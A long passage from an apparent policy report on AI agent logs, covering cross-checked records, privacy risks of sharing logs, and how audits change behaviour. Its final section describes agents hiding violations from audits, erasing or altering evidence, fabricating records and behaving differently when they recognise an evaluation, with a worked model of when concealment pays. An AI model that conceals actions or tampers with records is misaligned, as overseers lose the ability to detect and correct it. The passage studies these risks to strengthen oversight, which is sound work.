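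The travel agency may not need to install a second recorder, because the airline and the developer can keep their own records. If the agency deleted the look-up in entry 7, the airline's record would still show it. If the agency rewrote the reasoning in entry 9, the text would no longer match the developer's copy, assuming the developer had kept one. These comparisons would be much less reliable if one company owned the agent, the model and the booking system.

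It could also miss a change to Ana's request. The rules in *Hearsay* don't check users' prompts, and an agency that wanted to blame Ana would have a good reason to alter hers. Sending Ana a copy at the time would give her a record to compare with the agency's.

Airlines could go further and, like the browsers, refuse any cancellation an agent sends without an independent log's signed promise to record it. The agency could then no longer cancel a flight and decide later whether to record it. But Chrome could impose its rule because so many people used it, while an airline that acted alone might lose bookings. The rule also wouldn't cover the search of Ana's mailbox unless her email provider had a similar one.

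Zhao suggests that every organisation using an agent should name a second record for each type of important action, compare it with the agent's log regularly and keep only the details needed for the comparison. The agency and the airline could compare booking references, times and trace identifiers every night without exchanging emails or passport numbers. A cancellation that appeared only in the airline's record would need an explanation, even if no passenger had complained. Tom's cancellation would pass the check because both companies had recorded it accurately.

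## What sharing logs costs in privacy

To find out why the agent chose Tom's booking, somebody has to read the email the booking reference came from, because comparing the agency's records with the airline's would not explain it. That email also mentions that Tom's father is in hospital.

### What an agent collects

A chat log mostly contains what a user typed or uploaded and what the model replied, while an agent's log also includes material the agent fetched itself. Ana typed one request about a Friday flight, and the log of her run ended up including her passport number, a colleague's email and the airline's record of his fare. Surapani and colleagues point out that a single tool call can retrieve private data, change a file, send a message or start a transaction. After a few weeks, the log of an agent that runs someone's errands could contain their purchases, their address and much of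 their correspondence.

*AudAgent* (2025), which describes a tool for checking agents against privacy policies, sorts an agent's data into four flows, to and from the user and to and from outside services. It focuses mostly on what users give the agent and what the agent sends to outside services, since users may lose control of their data there. Tom's email reached the agent through one of the other flows, from a mailbox service. He was not the user and had no privacy policy to read or setting to turn off.

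Models may also reveal more private information when their instructions describe the recipient as software. In an example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model was given an invented patient's record and a policy on handling it. The model refused to reveal any of the nine personal details to a person, but it revealed all nine, including the diagnosis and insurance number, when the instructions described the recipient as an automated agent. This is one example chosen to illustrate the effect, but the effect matters when several agents work together, because their messages to each other can end up in the log.

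Personal data also spreads through a log as the agent works. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small language model process records of invented customers, then removed the fields that named each customer. The agent's explanations, tool calls and tool replies still exposed the customer in 127 of 144 runs, because the agent had repeated the details there.

### ChatGPT conversations in search results

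In 2025, ChatGPT users could create a public link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines find it. At the end of July, *Fast Company* reported that a Google search brought up nearly 4,500 of these conversations, some about mental health and relationships. The pages didn't show the user's name, but some people had typed details that identified them.

OpenAI removed the option within about a day. Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, called it a short-lived experiment and said it had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. OpenAI also worked with search engines to remove the pages from their results, but this could not remove copies people had already made. The news site 404 Media reported in August that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 conversations.

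These users had created a link and ticked a box, but many seem not to have understood that strangers would read the result. Consent would be even weaker for an agent's log. Ana might remember her request when she agreed to publish the run, but she might never have seen the email from Tom that the agent opened, and Tom would not have agreed to anything. Companies that invite users to publish runs should show them what the agent retrieved first and wait a few days before publishing, because nobody can reliably withdraw a log once others have copied it.

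### The New York Times and OpenAI's logs

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to train models. The *Times* and other news publishers asked for ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work.

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Her order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (Wang, 2025), covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, so for over four months OpenAI kept many people's chats after they had deleted them and could no longer see them.

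The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and the two sides agreed on 20 million. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business customers and companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample would therefore include few, if any, conversations with agents like the travel agency's.

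OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over the relevant conversations. The publishers wanted all of them. In November 2025 Wang sided with the publishers and ordered OpenAI to produce the full 20 million in de-identified form. OpenAI (2025) appealed to the district judge with several arguments:

- The users had no part in the case and no chance to object.
- De-identification removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it was not designed to remove private facts about someone's health, finances or immigration status.
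- A court order restricting who could read the logs would not help with the first disclosure, since the publishers' lawyers and experts would still read them.
- The *Times* had cited the same kind of private information when it resisted, so far successfully, handing over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also proposed an alternative in which the parties would search for passages that matched the publishers' articles, and OpenAI would hand over only the conversations that contained them. The publishers' expert had estimated that these made up between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Software would sort the remaining conversations by type and produce figures without showing anyone the text.

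Wang had reasoned that the other conversations were relevant too, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how people used ChatGPT for things unrelated to news. She also considered the safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the confidentiality order. She had rejected the plan to search first (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders, writing that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI complied, and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it limited access with controls designed to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant material.

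In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to block copied articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) that the parties were to discuss privacy protections for these logs in a confidential conference.

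The publishers complained that OpenAI had redacted links to their own websites and articles, which were what they were looking for, from the logs they received, according to MediaPost's *Publishers ask judge to sanction OpenAI*. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI and to stop it from relying on the 20 million logs. They alleged that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations and had falsely claimed that it could not search its logs. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, they counted about 19 billion automatic redactions in the sample, an average of about 950 per conversation.

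OpenAI denied hiding evidence. In August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that, as of 2 November, the court had still not decided whether training on the articles was lawful.

OpenAI's privacy argument was sound, and its proposal would have exposed far fewer people. But the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to search for evidence against itself. The court could have appointed an independent expert to run the agreed searches and read a small random sample of the conversations those searches did not return. This would have given the publishers a check on OpenAI and kept millions of users' conversations from both sides' lawyers.

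The preservation order also shows that a company can't fully control what happens to the logs it keeps. A travel agency might store transcripts to investigate its AI agent's mistakes and then have to give them to an opponent in an unrelated lawsuit. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it no longer than necessary. Keeping less data would protect Tom's email but could lose evidence he may need.

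### Removing names

In its filing, OpenAI mentioned a well-known failure of de-identification. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users with their names removed, and two *Times* reporters identified one of them from her searches.

Later that year Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. It replaced each subscriber's name with a number. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, showed how little someone would need to know about a subscriber to find them in the data.

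Their method scored every subscriber by how well their ratings and dates matched what an attacker knew. A match on an obscure film counted for more than a match on a popular one. The method reported a match only if the best score was well ahead of the second best. With eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, it could single out 99% of the subscribers. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. The researchers then compared the data with the public reviews of a few dozen people on the film website IMDb and found two very strong matches.

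The method works because few people watch the same handful of lesser-known films at about the same time. Agent runs are at least as distinctive. If the agency published Tom's log with "Passenger B" in place of his name, a colleague who knew he had lost his seat on a flight to Lisbon that Friday would recognise him and learn about his father.

AI has made this kind of identification easier. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI that its software had conducted with professionals, including 125 scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work, and so to its authors. Scientists are easier to find than most people because they publish descriptions of what they do. Still, identifying a person in a log no longer takes Narayanan and Shmatikov's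 skills.

Redaction can also remove the evidence while leaving the person identifiable. Xu and colleagues tested this on faults including one much like Tom's, in which software returned the wrong customer's records. They ran three invented business processes 240 times, with a fault in 210 of the runs. They prepared different versions of each log, gave them to a simple repair program and counted how many faults it corrected. A simulated attacker then tried to pick out the customer from a list of 32.

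| Version of the log | Faults corrected, of 210 | Runs in which the attacker singled out the customer, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 210 | 65 |
| Emails, phone numbers and similar patterns removed | 140 | 225 |
| Fields about the records' owner removed | 140 | 221 |
| Redacted with Presidio, a widely available tool | 184 | 202 |
| Counts and technical measurements only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparisons in place of names | 210 | 0 |
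| Consistent pseudonyms within each run | 210 | 0 |

The complete log looks safer than the redacted ones only because of how the attack was scored. The complete log exposed the right customer in all 240 runs, but it often exposed other customers too, so the attacker could not tell which was the right one. The redaction software removed many of the other customers but missed some of the right customer's details, such as an encoded email address.

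A comparison is a statement, such as "none of these records belongs to the customer who made the request", that the company works out before sharing the log so that readers don't need the names involved. Pseudonyms let readers make the comparison themselves. In a separate test with 42 faults, an independently written repair program corrected all 42 with pseudonyms and 39 with comparisons. Comparisons cover only what the company thought to check, and these left out details the program needed.

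This is good evidence for replacing the names in entries 3 and 8 of Tom's log with "Customer A" and "Passenger B". But the agency should choose new pseudonyms for every run. When Xu and colleagues used the same pseudonyms in every log, an attacker could perfectly distinguish pairs of logs that shared a customer and data from unrelated pairs. An attacker who can link a hundred of Tom's trips needs to identify only one of them to learn about all the others.

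The zeros in the table also apply only to an attacker who searches for names, email addresses and account numbers in the formats the researchers had planned for. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could single out the customer in 97 of 240 runs in every version, including those with no names. Removing seven counts from the version with comparisons stopped this attack, and the original repair program still corrected every fault. A company could make a similar change if it knew which number identified people, but it can't list everything an acquaintance, employer or former partner might know.

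How much redaction hinders an investigation depends on what the investigator needs to know. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for working out which of several agents had written each part of a text. Replacing names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders made almost no difference, because the method did not rely on them. An investigator could work from a heavily redacted log to find out which agent gave the order to cancel a flight, but not to find out whose flight it was.

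### Summaries written by a model

Companies can avoid sharing the text at all and publish descriptions of what their logs contain. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, came out in December 2024 and was the model for its later studies of agents. It works in five steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and describes what the user wanted in a sentence or so, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
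3. Claude writes a title and a short summary for each group, again without identifying details.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate users, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information.
5. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse without opening a conversation.

If the travel agency used Clio, its analysts might see a large group called "cancel a business flight". Clio would probably put Tom's run in that group and lose the fact that the booking reference came from somebody else's email. The fourth step would keep a separate group for such runs only if there were enough of them, so Clio, like Anthropic's study of tool calls, would probably miss a rare fault.

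Its privacy protections are also weaker than they look, because they rely on group size and on a model to detect private information. *Cliopatra* (2026) showed how to defeat both. The attacker submits many conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to make the summary repeat the target's details. The group then appears to contain many people, although the attacker wrote all but one of the conversations.

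In a test on invented medical conversations, an attacker who knew only a person's basic demographics and one symptom could recover the person's medical history from Clio's output in 39% of cases. The attacker had to put text into the system and read the published summaries, and both would be easier with agents. An agent reads emails from strangers, so an attacker might be able to insert text without an account.

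### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does not depend on guessing what an attacker knows. It limits how much any one person's data can change what a company publishes. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of logs D and D′ that differ by one run, and any set of possible results S:

> P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

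Here P means probability, and ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy people lose. At ε = 0, the published result would be unrelated to the logs. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with someone's run in the data as without it. If a reader thought there was an even chance that the data included a particular run, seeing the result could raise that estimate to about 62% at most.

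Suppose a company finds 1,240 runs in which its agent deleted files without asking. If it published exact counts, someone could compare the count for all customers with the count for all customers except one. If the second count were 1,239, they would know that the agent had done this in one of that customer's runs. To prevent this, the company adds a random number to each count before publishing it. The number is drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values rare.

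The spread of the noise depends on how much one run can change the count, which is 1, divided by ε:

> scale = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2
>
> standard deviation = 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8

About 95% of the time the noise will be between −6 and 6, so the company will probably publish a figure between 1,234 and 1,246. That error of half a percent makes no difference to a regulator deciding whether the agent deletes too many files. The company's method of identifying these runs is likely to introduce a much larger error. If it misjudged one run in ten, the count could be wrong by more than a hundred.

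But readers can't use the figure to explain any single deletion. The guarantee keeps the result almost the same whether or not a particular run is in the data, so nobody can learn from it whether one user's files disappeared, let alone why. Small counts are also less reliable. If an agency had three wrong cancellations in a month, noise of the same size would change the figure by three or more about 22% of the time, and readers could not tell that month from one with no wrong cancellations.

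The calculation above protects only one run, and a person may have many. To protect everything about a customer who could have up to 20 of the runs, the company has to use a scale of 40 instead of 2. The published figure would then be within about 120 of the true one 95 per cent of the time, which is still accurate enough to show a large trend. Publishing more figures also weakens the protection. Ten counts at ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of up to 5, and e^5 is about 148, which is a very weak guarantee. A company that publishes a new table every day has to make each figure less accurate or accept that its customers' protection will weaken over time.

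Differential privacy can apply to descriptions as well as numbers. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, proposes a system similar to Clio in which noise affects both the grouping of conversations and the choice of keywords for each group. The model that writes a group's summary receives only the keywords, so an attack like the one in *Cliopatra* should reveal little about any one person. The summaries lose detail, however, because a phrase that appears in only one run is unlikely to become a keyword.

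### Reading rooms

An investigator who needs the details can read them in a room where the company or a court controls the equipment and nobody can take a copy away. METR's investigators worked in a similar way at OpenAI's offices. This arrangement keeps a visitor from leaving with a million emails on a laptop, though the visitor may still remember private details, such as the illness of Tom's father.

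Controlled access can burden the people inspecting the data. In the *Times* case, OpenAI proposed in September 2024 that the publishers inspect its training data in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops it supplied. OpenAI said it had no efficient way to search the data itself. Wang then called the arrangement a "very, very tightly controlled environment" and ordered the parties to set it up. The law firms representing the *Times* and the Daily News newspapers had no offices in the city. According to the News Plaintiffs, their side had to make numerous cross-country trips and exchange dozens of emails and calls to inspect the data.

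That November, the *Times* accused OpenAI of destroying data. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had asked for a change to one of the machines, and that this change had erased the folder structure on a temporary drive where the *Times* was wrongly storing its searches. OpenAI said that no actual data was lost and that the *Times* only needed to rerun the searches. Whoever was at fault, investigators should not have to keep their working notes on a machine that the company under investigation can change.

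It would be better for a court, regulator or independent archive to control the room and provide enough computing power for readers to use their own search tools. Readers could take out only notes and extracts that someone had checked for personal data. The checker should not work for the company, since OpenAI's redactions suggest that the parties can easily disagree about what to remove. This arrangement would be too expensive for most complaints about a single cancelled flight, but a consumer group could use it to pursue forty such complaints together.

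### Recording who reads the logs

A record of everyone who opens a log helps catch people who read it without a good reason. Google Cloud's Access Transparency service records what Google's staff do when they access a business customer's content. It covers many of Google's AI services, including the one for running agents. A separate record shows access by the customer's own staff.

The service does not record Google staff's access to data in some forecasting tools, or where customers run their own trained models in software packages they built themselves. In some circumstances, Google also leaves staff access out of the records whichever of its cloud services the customer uses. A customer who finds no entries therefore cannot be certain that nobody at Google has looked at their data.

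The records of who opened a log also go to the company that runs the agent rather than to the person the log describes. If the travel agency ran its agent on Google's service, the agency could find out that a Google engineer had opened Tom's log, but Tom could not. He might get the dates and purposes from the agency under his right of access to personal data, as the customer of the Finnish bank did, but only if the agency recorded them and he thought to ask. A company that lets auditors or researchers read its logs could notify the people concerned afterwards, at least when someone had read their private messages and not just counted their bookings.

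Recording who reads the logs deters misuse best among people who have something to lose, such as employees, licensed auditors and lawyers. It can't undo a disclosure, and it does nothing to stop a stranger with a downloaded copy. This is another reason to keep full logs in a controlled place and limit what leaves it.

### Trends and single incidents

Companies should publish counts with differential privacy so that people can spot trends. Summaries like Clio's help companies discover what to count, but only trusted analysts should see them unless companies add a stronger privacy guarantee, because anyone who can insert text and read the results may be able to attack them. With either the counts or the summaries, people can see that an agent has begun cancelling more flights without asking, and Tom's name doesn't have to appear.

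To investigate one incident, somebody has to read the complete run. The safest way is to admit a few named readers to a controlled room, record what they open and let them take out an extract with pseudonyms that are consistent within that run. An investigator would still read Tom's email about his father's illness, which Tom might reasonably accept if he had asked for the investigation. Reading the same email would be harder to justify if the agency had chosen his run at random for an audit. The auditor could first look at a comparison showing that the two names differed, and open the email only if the cause was still unclear.

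## Whether developers and agents behave differently when logs are read

If the travel agency knows auditors will compare the names on its cancellations, it can respond in three ways. It can make its agent stop whenever the passenger's name differs from the customer's. It can send difficult bookings to a telephone line, so they never appear in the agent's figures. Or it can stop storing the airline's replies, so auditors have no passenger's name to compare. Auditors would find fewer mismatches in all three cases, but only the first would ensure that Tom keeps his seat.

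People who read the logs have to distinguish better behaviour from behaviour that only looks better on the chosen measure, and from logs that record less. An AI agent may also adapt if its training rewards it for how its work looks to whoever scores it.

### Watching results and watching actions

Prat (2005) showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that the benefit to an employer of seeing more of what an employee does depends on whether the employer sees results or actions. Economists have often argued that seeing more can only help the employer.

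His main example is easier to follow if it is about investment advisers. Half of all advisers are able, and half of the companies they assess are bargains. An able adviser always recognises a bargain but can only guess about a bad investment. A poor adviser guesses every time. Advisers don't know which type they are, and they want their clients to think they are able.

An adviser whose analysis points to "buy" has a 3 in 5 chance of being able, compared with 1 in 3 for an adviser whose analysis points to "don't buy". Suppose clients expect advisers to follow their analysis, and can see both the advice and how the company turned out. They would then judge an adviser's chance of being able like this:

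| Advice | If the company was a bargain | If it was a bad investment |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 2 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| Don't buy | 0 | 1 in 2 |

Recommending "buy" never makes advisers look worse, so they recommend it whatever their analysis shows. The client gets the right advice half the time and learns nothing about the adviser's ability. If the client finds out only whether the advice was right, advisers do best by following their analysis, which makes them right five times in eight and lets the client learn something about their ability.

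The harm arises only when one finding is much better evidence of an adviser's ability than the other. If able advisers misjudged a bad investment no more than a quarter of the time, clients could watch the advice without distorting it, and they would learn more from watching.

A transcript is mostly a record of actions. A manager who expects strangers to read every step might make the agent ask "Are you sure?" before each cancellation, because that looks careful. Ana would soon click "yes" without reading, and the question wouldn't tell her that the booking was in Tom's name. Prat's model is about people protecting their careers, so it is only suggestive about software. But a developer that trained an agent on how responsible its logs looked could end up with the same problem.

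Prat also found that when people can see results more reliably, they can see more of the actions without encouraging conformity. He gives the example of Sweden, where citizens have no right to see the papers behind a public decision until the government has carried it out. Similarly, the agency could wait to publish its runs until passengers have had time to complain, then publish them with the outcome of each complaint.

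Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, showed that watching an expert's results can also make decisions worse when some mistakes do more harm than others. If 99 cancellation requests in 100 are straightforward, an agent judged on how often it is right does best by cancelling without asking. But if that leaves one passenger stranded at an airport, that passenger may lose more than the other 99 customers would have lost by answering a question. The agency should therefore weight each mistake by the harm it does.

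### Why more audits can find fewer violations

Unlike Prat's advisers, an AI agent can sometimes hide what it does. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models a company that decides how often to audit its agent and how heavily to penalise violations. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much to conceal, for instance by rewriting its command history or using part of a system that keeps fewer logs.

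In the model, more auditing deters some violations but makes the remaining violators hide better. As a result, more audits can lower the chance of catching a remaining violator and increase the harm that violator does to others.

The following figures are invented. A violation gains the agent 30 points, and the penalty if an audit detects it is 100. Hiding it costs 10 points and cuts the chance of detection by 80%. If a is the audit rate:

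> gain from an open violation = 30 − 100a
>
> gain from a hidden violation = 30 − 10 − 20a = 20 − 20a

| Audit rate | Gain if open | Gain if hidden | What the violator does | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 18 | Acts openly | 10% |
| 30% | 0 | 14 | Hides | 6% |
| 50% | −20 | 10 | Hides | 10% |
| 100% | −70 | 0 | Breaks even by hiding | 20% |

The agent starts hiding its violations once the audit rate passes 12.5%. A company that raised its rate from 10% to 30% would therefore detect fewer violations. It might conclude that its agent had improved, although the agent was breaking the rules just as often. If the agent could not erase the record, hiding would be pointless, and any audit rate above 30% would deter the agent from breaking the rules.

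A heavier penalty can replace some of the audits, but only if some evidence survives. In this example a fifth of it survives, so at a 10% audit rate a penalty above 1,000 would deter the agent. If the agent could erase all the evidence by giving up 10 points, it would gain 20 whatever the penalty. The company would then have to increase the number of points the agent loses by hiding evidence, reduce what it gains from a violation, or reward it for stopping. At the 50% audit rate in the table, a reward of more than 10 points for stopping would be enough.

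Rare audits also deter violations only if the agent can't find out which runs the company will audit. If the agent could learn this in advance by giving up 5 points, it would commit violations only in the unaudited runs. The company would then have to audit more than 83% of runs to deter it, no matter how large the penalty.

Gans and Holden use the model to explain the attack on Hugging Face. A published description of the benchmark led OpenAI's agents to expect a check on whether they had exploited the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to defeat that check, although OpenAI's grader didn't make one. The agents also had little to lose, because the worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which could only deprive them of credit for that task. If the task had no permitted solution, they would get no credit for stopping either. Investigators observed attempts to alter the evidence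 of the main break-in, but the evidence survived them.

The explanation is plausible, but Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that the model's prediction is theoretical, not a measurement of how real agents respond to audits. A penalty for an AI agent is usually a lower score in training, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that calling something a penalty need not change which action the agent prefers.

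### Surgeons' report cards

The effects of being watched are easier to measure in people. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew more about their patients than the adjustments could capture.

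*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. It used patients' hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year to measure how ill they had been. After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7–5.3% healthier by these measures than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. People admitted with heart attacks, whom hospitals could hardly turn away, showed no such change. This suggests surgeons were choosing healthier patients for bypasses. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons admitted doing so because of the report cards.

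Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards harmed patients, at least in the short run. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse overall, and their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The report cards also did some good, because very ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements, but they looked mainly at patients who had surgery and so could not count those surgeons had turned away.

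A travel agency that had to publish its agent's error rate could lower that rate by refusing complicated bookings, leaving those customers to wait on the telephone. To detect this, readers would need to see every request the agency received, including those that never reached the agent.

This behaviour may be less common when readers keep what they find private. Healthcare Economist (2012), a blog, summarised research that found both patient selection and quality improvements when report cards were public. It argued that hospitals have less incentive to do either when the figures stay private. Confidential audits might therefore avoid some gaming but also lead to less improvement.

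### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County got better results from publishing restaurant inspections. In January 1998 inspectors began giving each restaurant a card with its hygiene grade, and cities gradually required restaurants to display it in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 restaurants before and after the change. Hygiene scores rose by about 5%. Scores had not affected revenue before the cards, but restaurants with an A now earned 5% more than they would have with a B.

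The inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records across California. They estimated that the cards had cut admissions for food-related illness by 20%. With more data and a better method, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this result did not hold up.

There is good evidence that the scores rose but much weaker evidence that the food became safer. Restaurants still had less room to manipulate their results than surgeons, who could refer their riskiest patients elsewhere. The county chose the inspectors and the format of the card, and more than 85% of inspections were random.

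### California's self-driving reports

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often a car "disengaged", meaning its self-driving system failed or a human driver had to take over for safety. The state let companies decide much of what to count. Digital Trends called the definition fuzzy because companies could disagree about when safety required a driver to step in.

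Apple reported a disengagement every 1.1 miles for 2018. It also reported only 28 "important" disengagements in the 56,135 miles its cars had driven since July that year, or one every 2,005 miles, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019). The figure improved about 1,800-fold because the definition changed, not the cars. Waymo (2019) announced one disengagement every 11,017 miles for the same year. MacRumors noted that there was no standard way to compare the companies.

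Apple's reported rate then improved to one every 118 miles in 2019 and one every 145 in 2020, according to Fortune (2021). Its cars also drove only about 7,500 miles in 2019, compared with almost 80,000 in 2018. The cars may have improved, but easier routes or a stricter view of what counted could have produced the same change. A company that wanted a good figure could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

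The California DMV has since proposed replacing disengagement reports with more precise measures, including police notices of traffic violations by self-driving cars and a defined class of system failures. The rules it adopted in April 2026 also require companies to report more about collisions and mileage, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Police notices are especially useful because the company doesn't write them. The equivalent for an AI travel agent would be the number of cancellations that airlines had to reverse.

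### Recording less

A company that can't improve its figures may still be able to stop collecting them. It could turn off the storage of model reasoning or delete it sooner, and its staff could discuss mistakes by telephone instead of writing reports. Each decision might have an ordinary explanation, such as cost or customers' privacy, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company wanted to keep its records from being read.

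Officials have made a related argument for secrecy for decades. In the Watergate case, the US Supreme Court accepted that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances", as Prat recounts. Britain's code on open government protected internal advice for the same reason. These are predictions rather than measurements of behaviour, and they come from institutions with an interest in keeping their discussions private. They apply more strongly to engineers discussing a fault than to tool calls, which software can record automatically whether or not people worry about appearances.

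There is little direct evidence that companies have cut their agents' logs because outsiders gained access. There is better evidence that the documents companies write for outsiders can differ from what their software does. After the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* compared the privacy policies of more than 2,500 apps with the data the apps actually sent. It found that relying on companies' own accounts could miss over 70% of privacy violations. Cruise's written reports similarly left out the dragging, and the video exposed the omission.

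Access rules can add to the temptation to keep fewer records. If the agency must hand over whatever logs it holds but has no duty to keep any, the easiest way to comply is to keep less. The agency has some reason to keep the log, since it might need it as evidence against the developer, but a small agency that rarely faces claims may not find that reason strong enough.

### What models learn from their readers

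Agents can leave misleading records too. According to *Give your agent a job it cannot finish* (Neely, 2026), OpenAI reported on 3 December 2026 that its audits had found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The account does not show that the models did this because they expected an audit, and they may only have been trying to finish the task.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable record. Neely adds that the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes. Training a model against its readable reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns more generally that monitoring can corrupt the signal it depends on. Developers who use logs both to find faults and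 to score models in training therefore risk making the logs less useful as evidence.

Published logs might influence models whose developers never meant to use the logs. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the web, which may include logs that anyone can download. If the agency published thousands of runs with auditors' comments, a later model could learn which mistakes to avoid, but also which mistakes auditors tend to notice and what an audited run looks like.

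The size of this effect is unclear. The Hugging Face attack shows that public information about oversight can change what agents do, but it does not show that the agents had absorbed the information in training. Publishers can put a unique string in every file so that developers can filter the logs out of training data, but this works only if developers look for the string and people who copy the logs leave it in. The agency could reduce the risk further by publishing the runs without the auditors' selection rules.

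### How each group of readers changes the incentives

| Who reads | What is likely to improve | How companies or agents may adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and deployers | Faults that staff can fix quietly | Staff write down less about their own mistakes; training rewards logs that look good |
| Affected people | Care over individual cases | The company keeps shorter logs or writes vague receipts |
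| Auditors | Faults that customers rarely notice | The agent behaves well when it recognises an audit; the company looks for a lenient auditor |
| The public | Faults that affect a company's reputation | The company avoids hard cases or redefines its measures |

Tom is harder to mislead than the others in one respect, because he knows he lost a seat he wanted to keep, however careful the steps in the log look. The agency also can't predict which passengers will complain, so complaints work a little like random audits. But they don't catch an agent that overcharges people by an amount too small to notice.

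Auditors can look for that, provided the company doesn't choose and pay them, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. Publicity adds pressure from customers and rivals, which seems to have changed both restaurants' scores and which patients surgeons chose. Letting the public read logs is therefore most useful where companies can't choose which cases count.

### Random checks, fixed records and honest reports

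Auditors should draw a random sample of logs after the runs have finished, when neither the company nor the agent can change its behaviour in response. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, so auditors should also use ordinary runs where they can. Sampling also spares them from reading every log, which can take a great deal of computing power even when an AI does the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's investigators at OpenAI needed their limit raised from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

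Predictable checks are easier to avoid. *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied an online art platform that required artists to label work made with AI. When the platform began detecting such work automatically from the data attached to each file, artists adapted to the rules and evasion rebounded. Unlabelled pictures also attracted more attention and sales, which made evasion more profitable. AI could speed up this kind of adaptation. In the model by Jin and colleagues, the regulator must invest more before monitoring deters a company that uses AI to redesign its violations cheaply.

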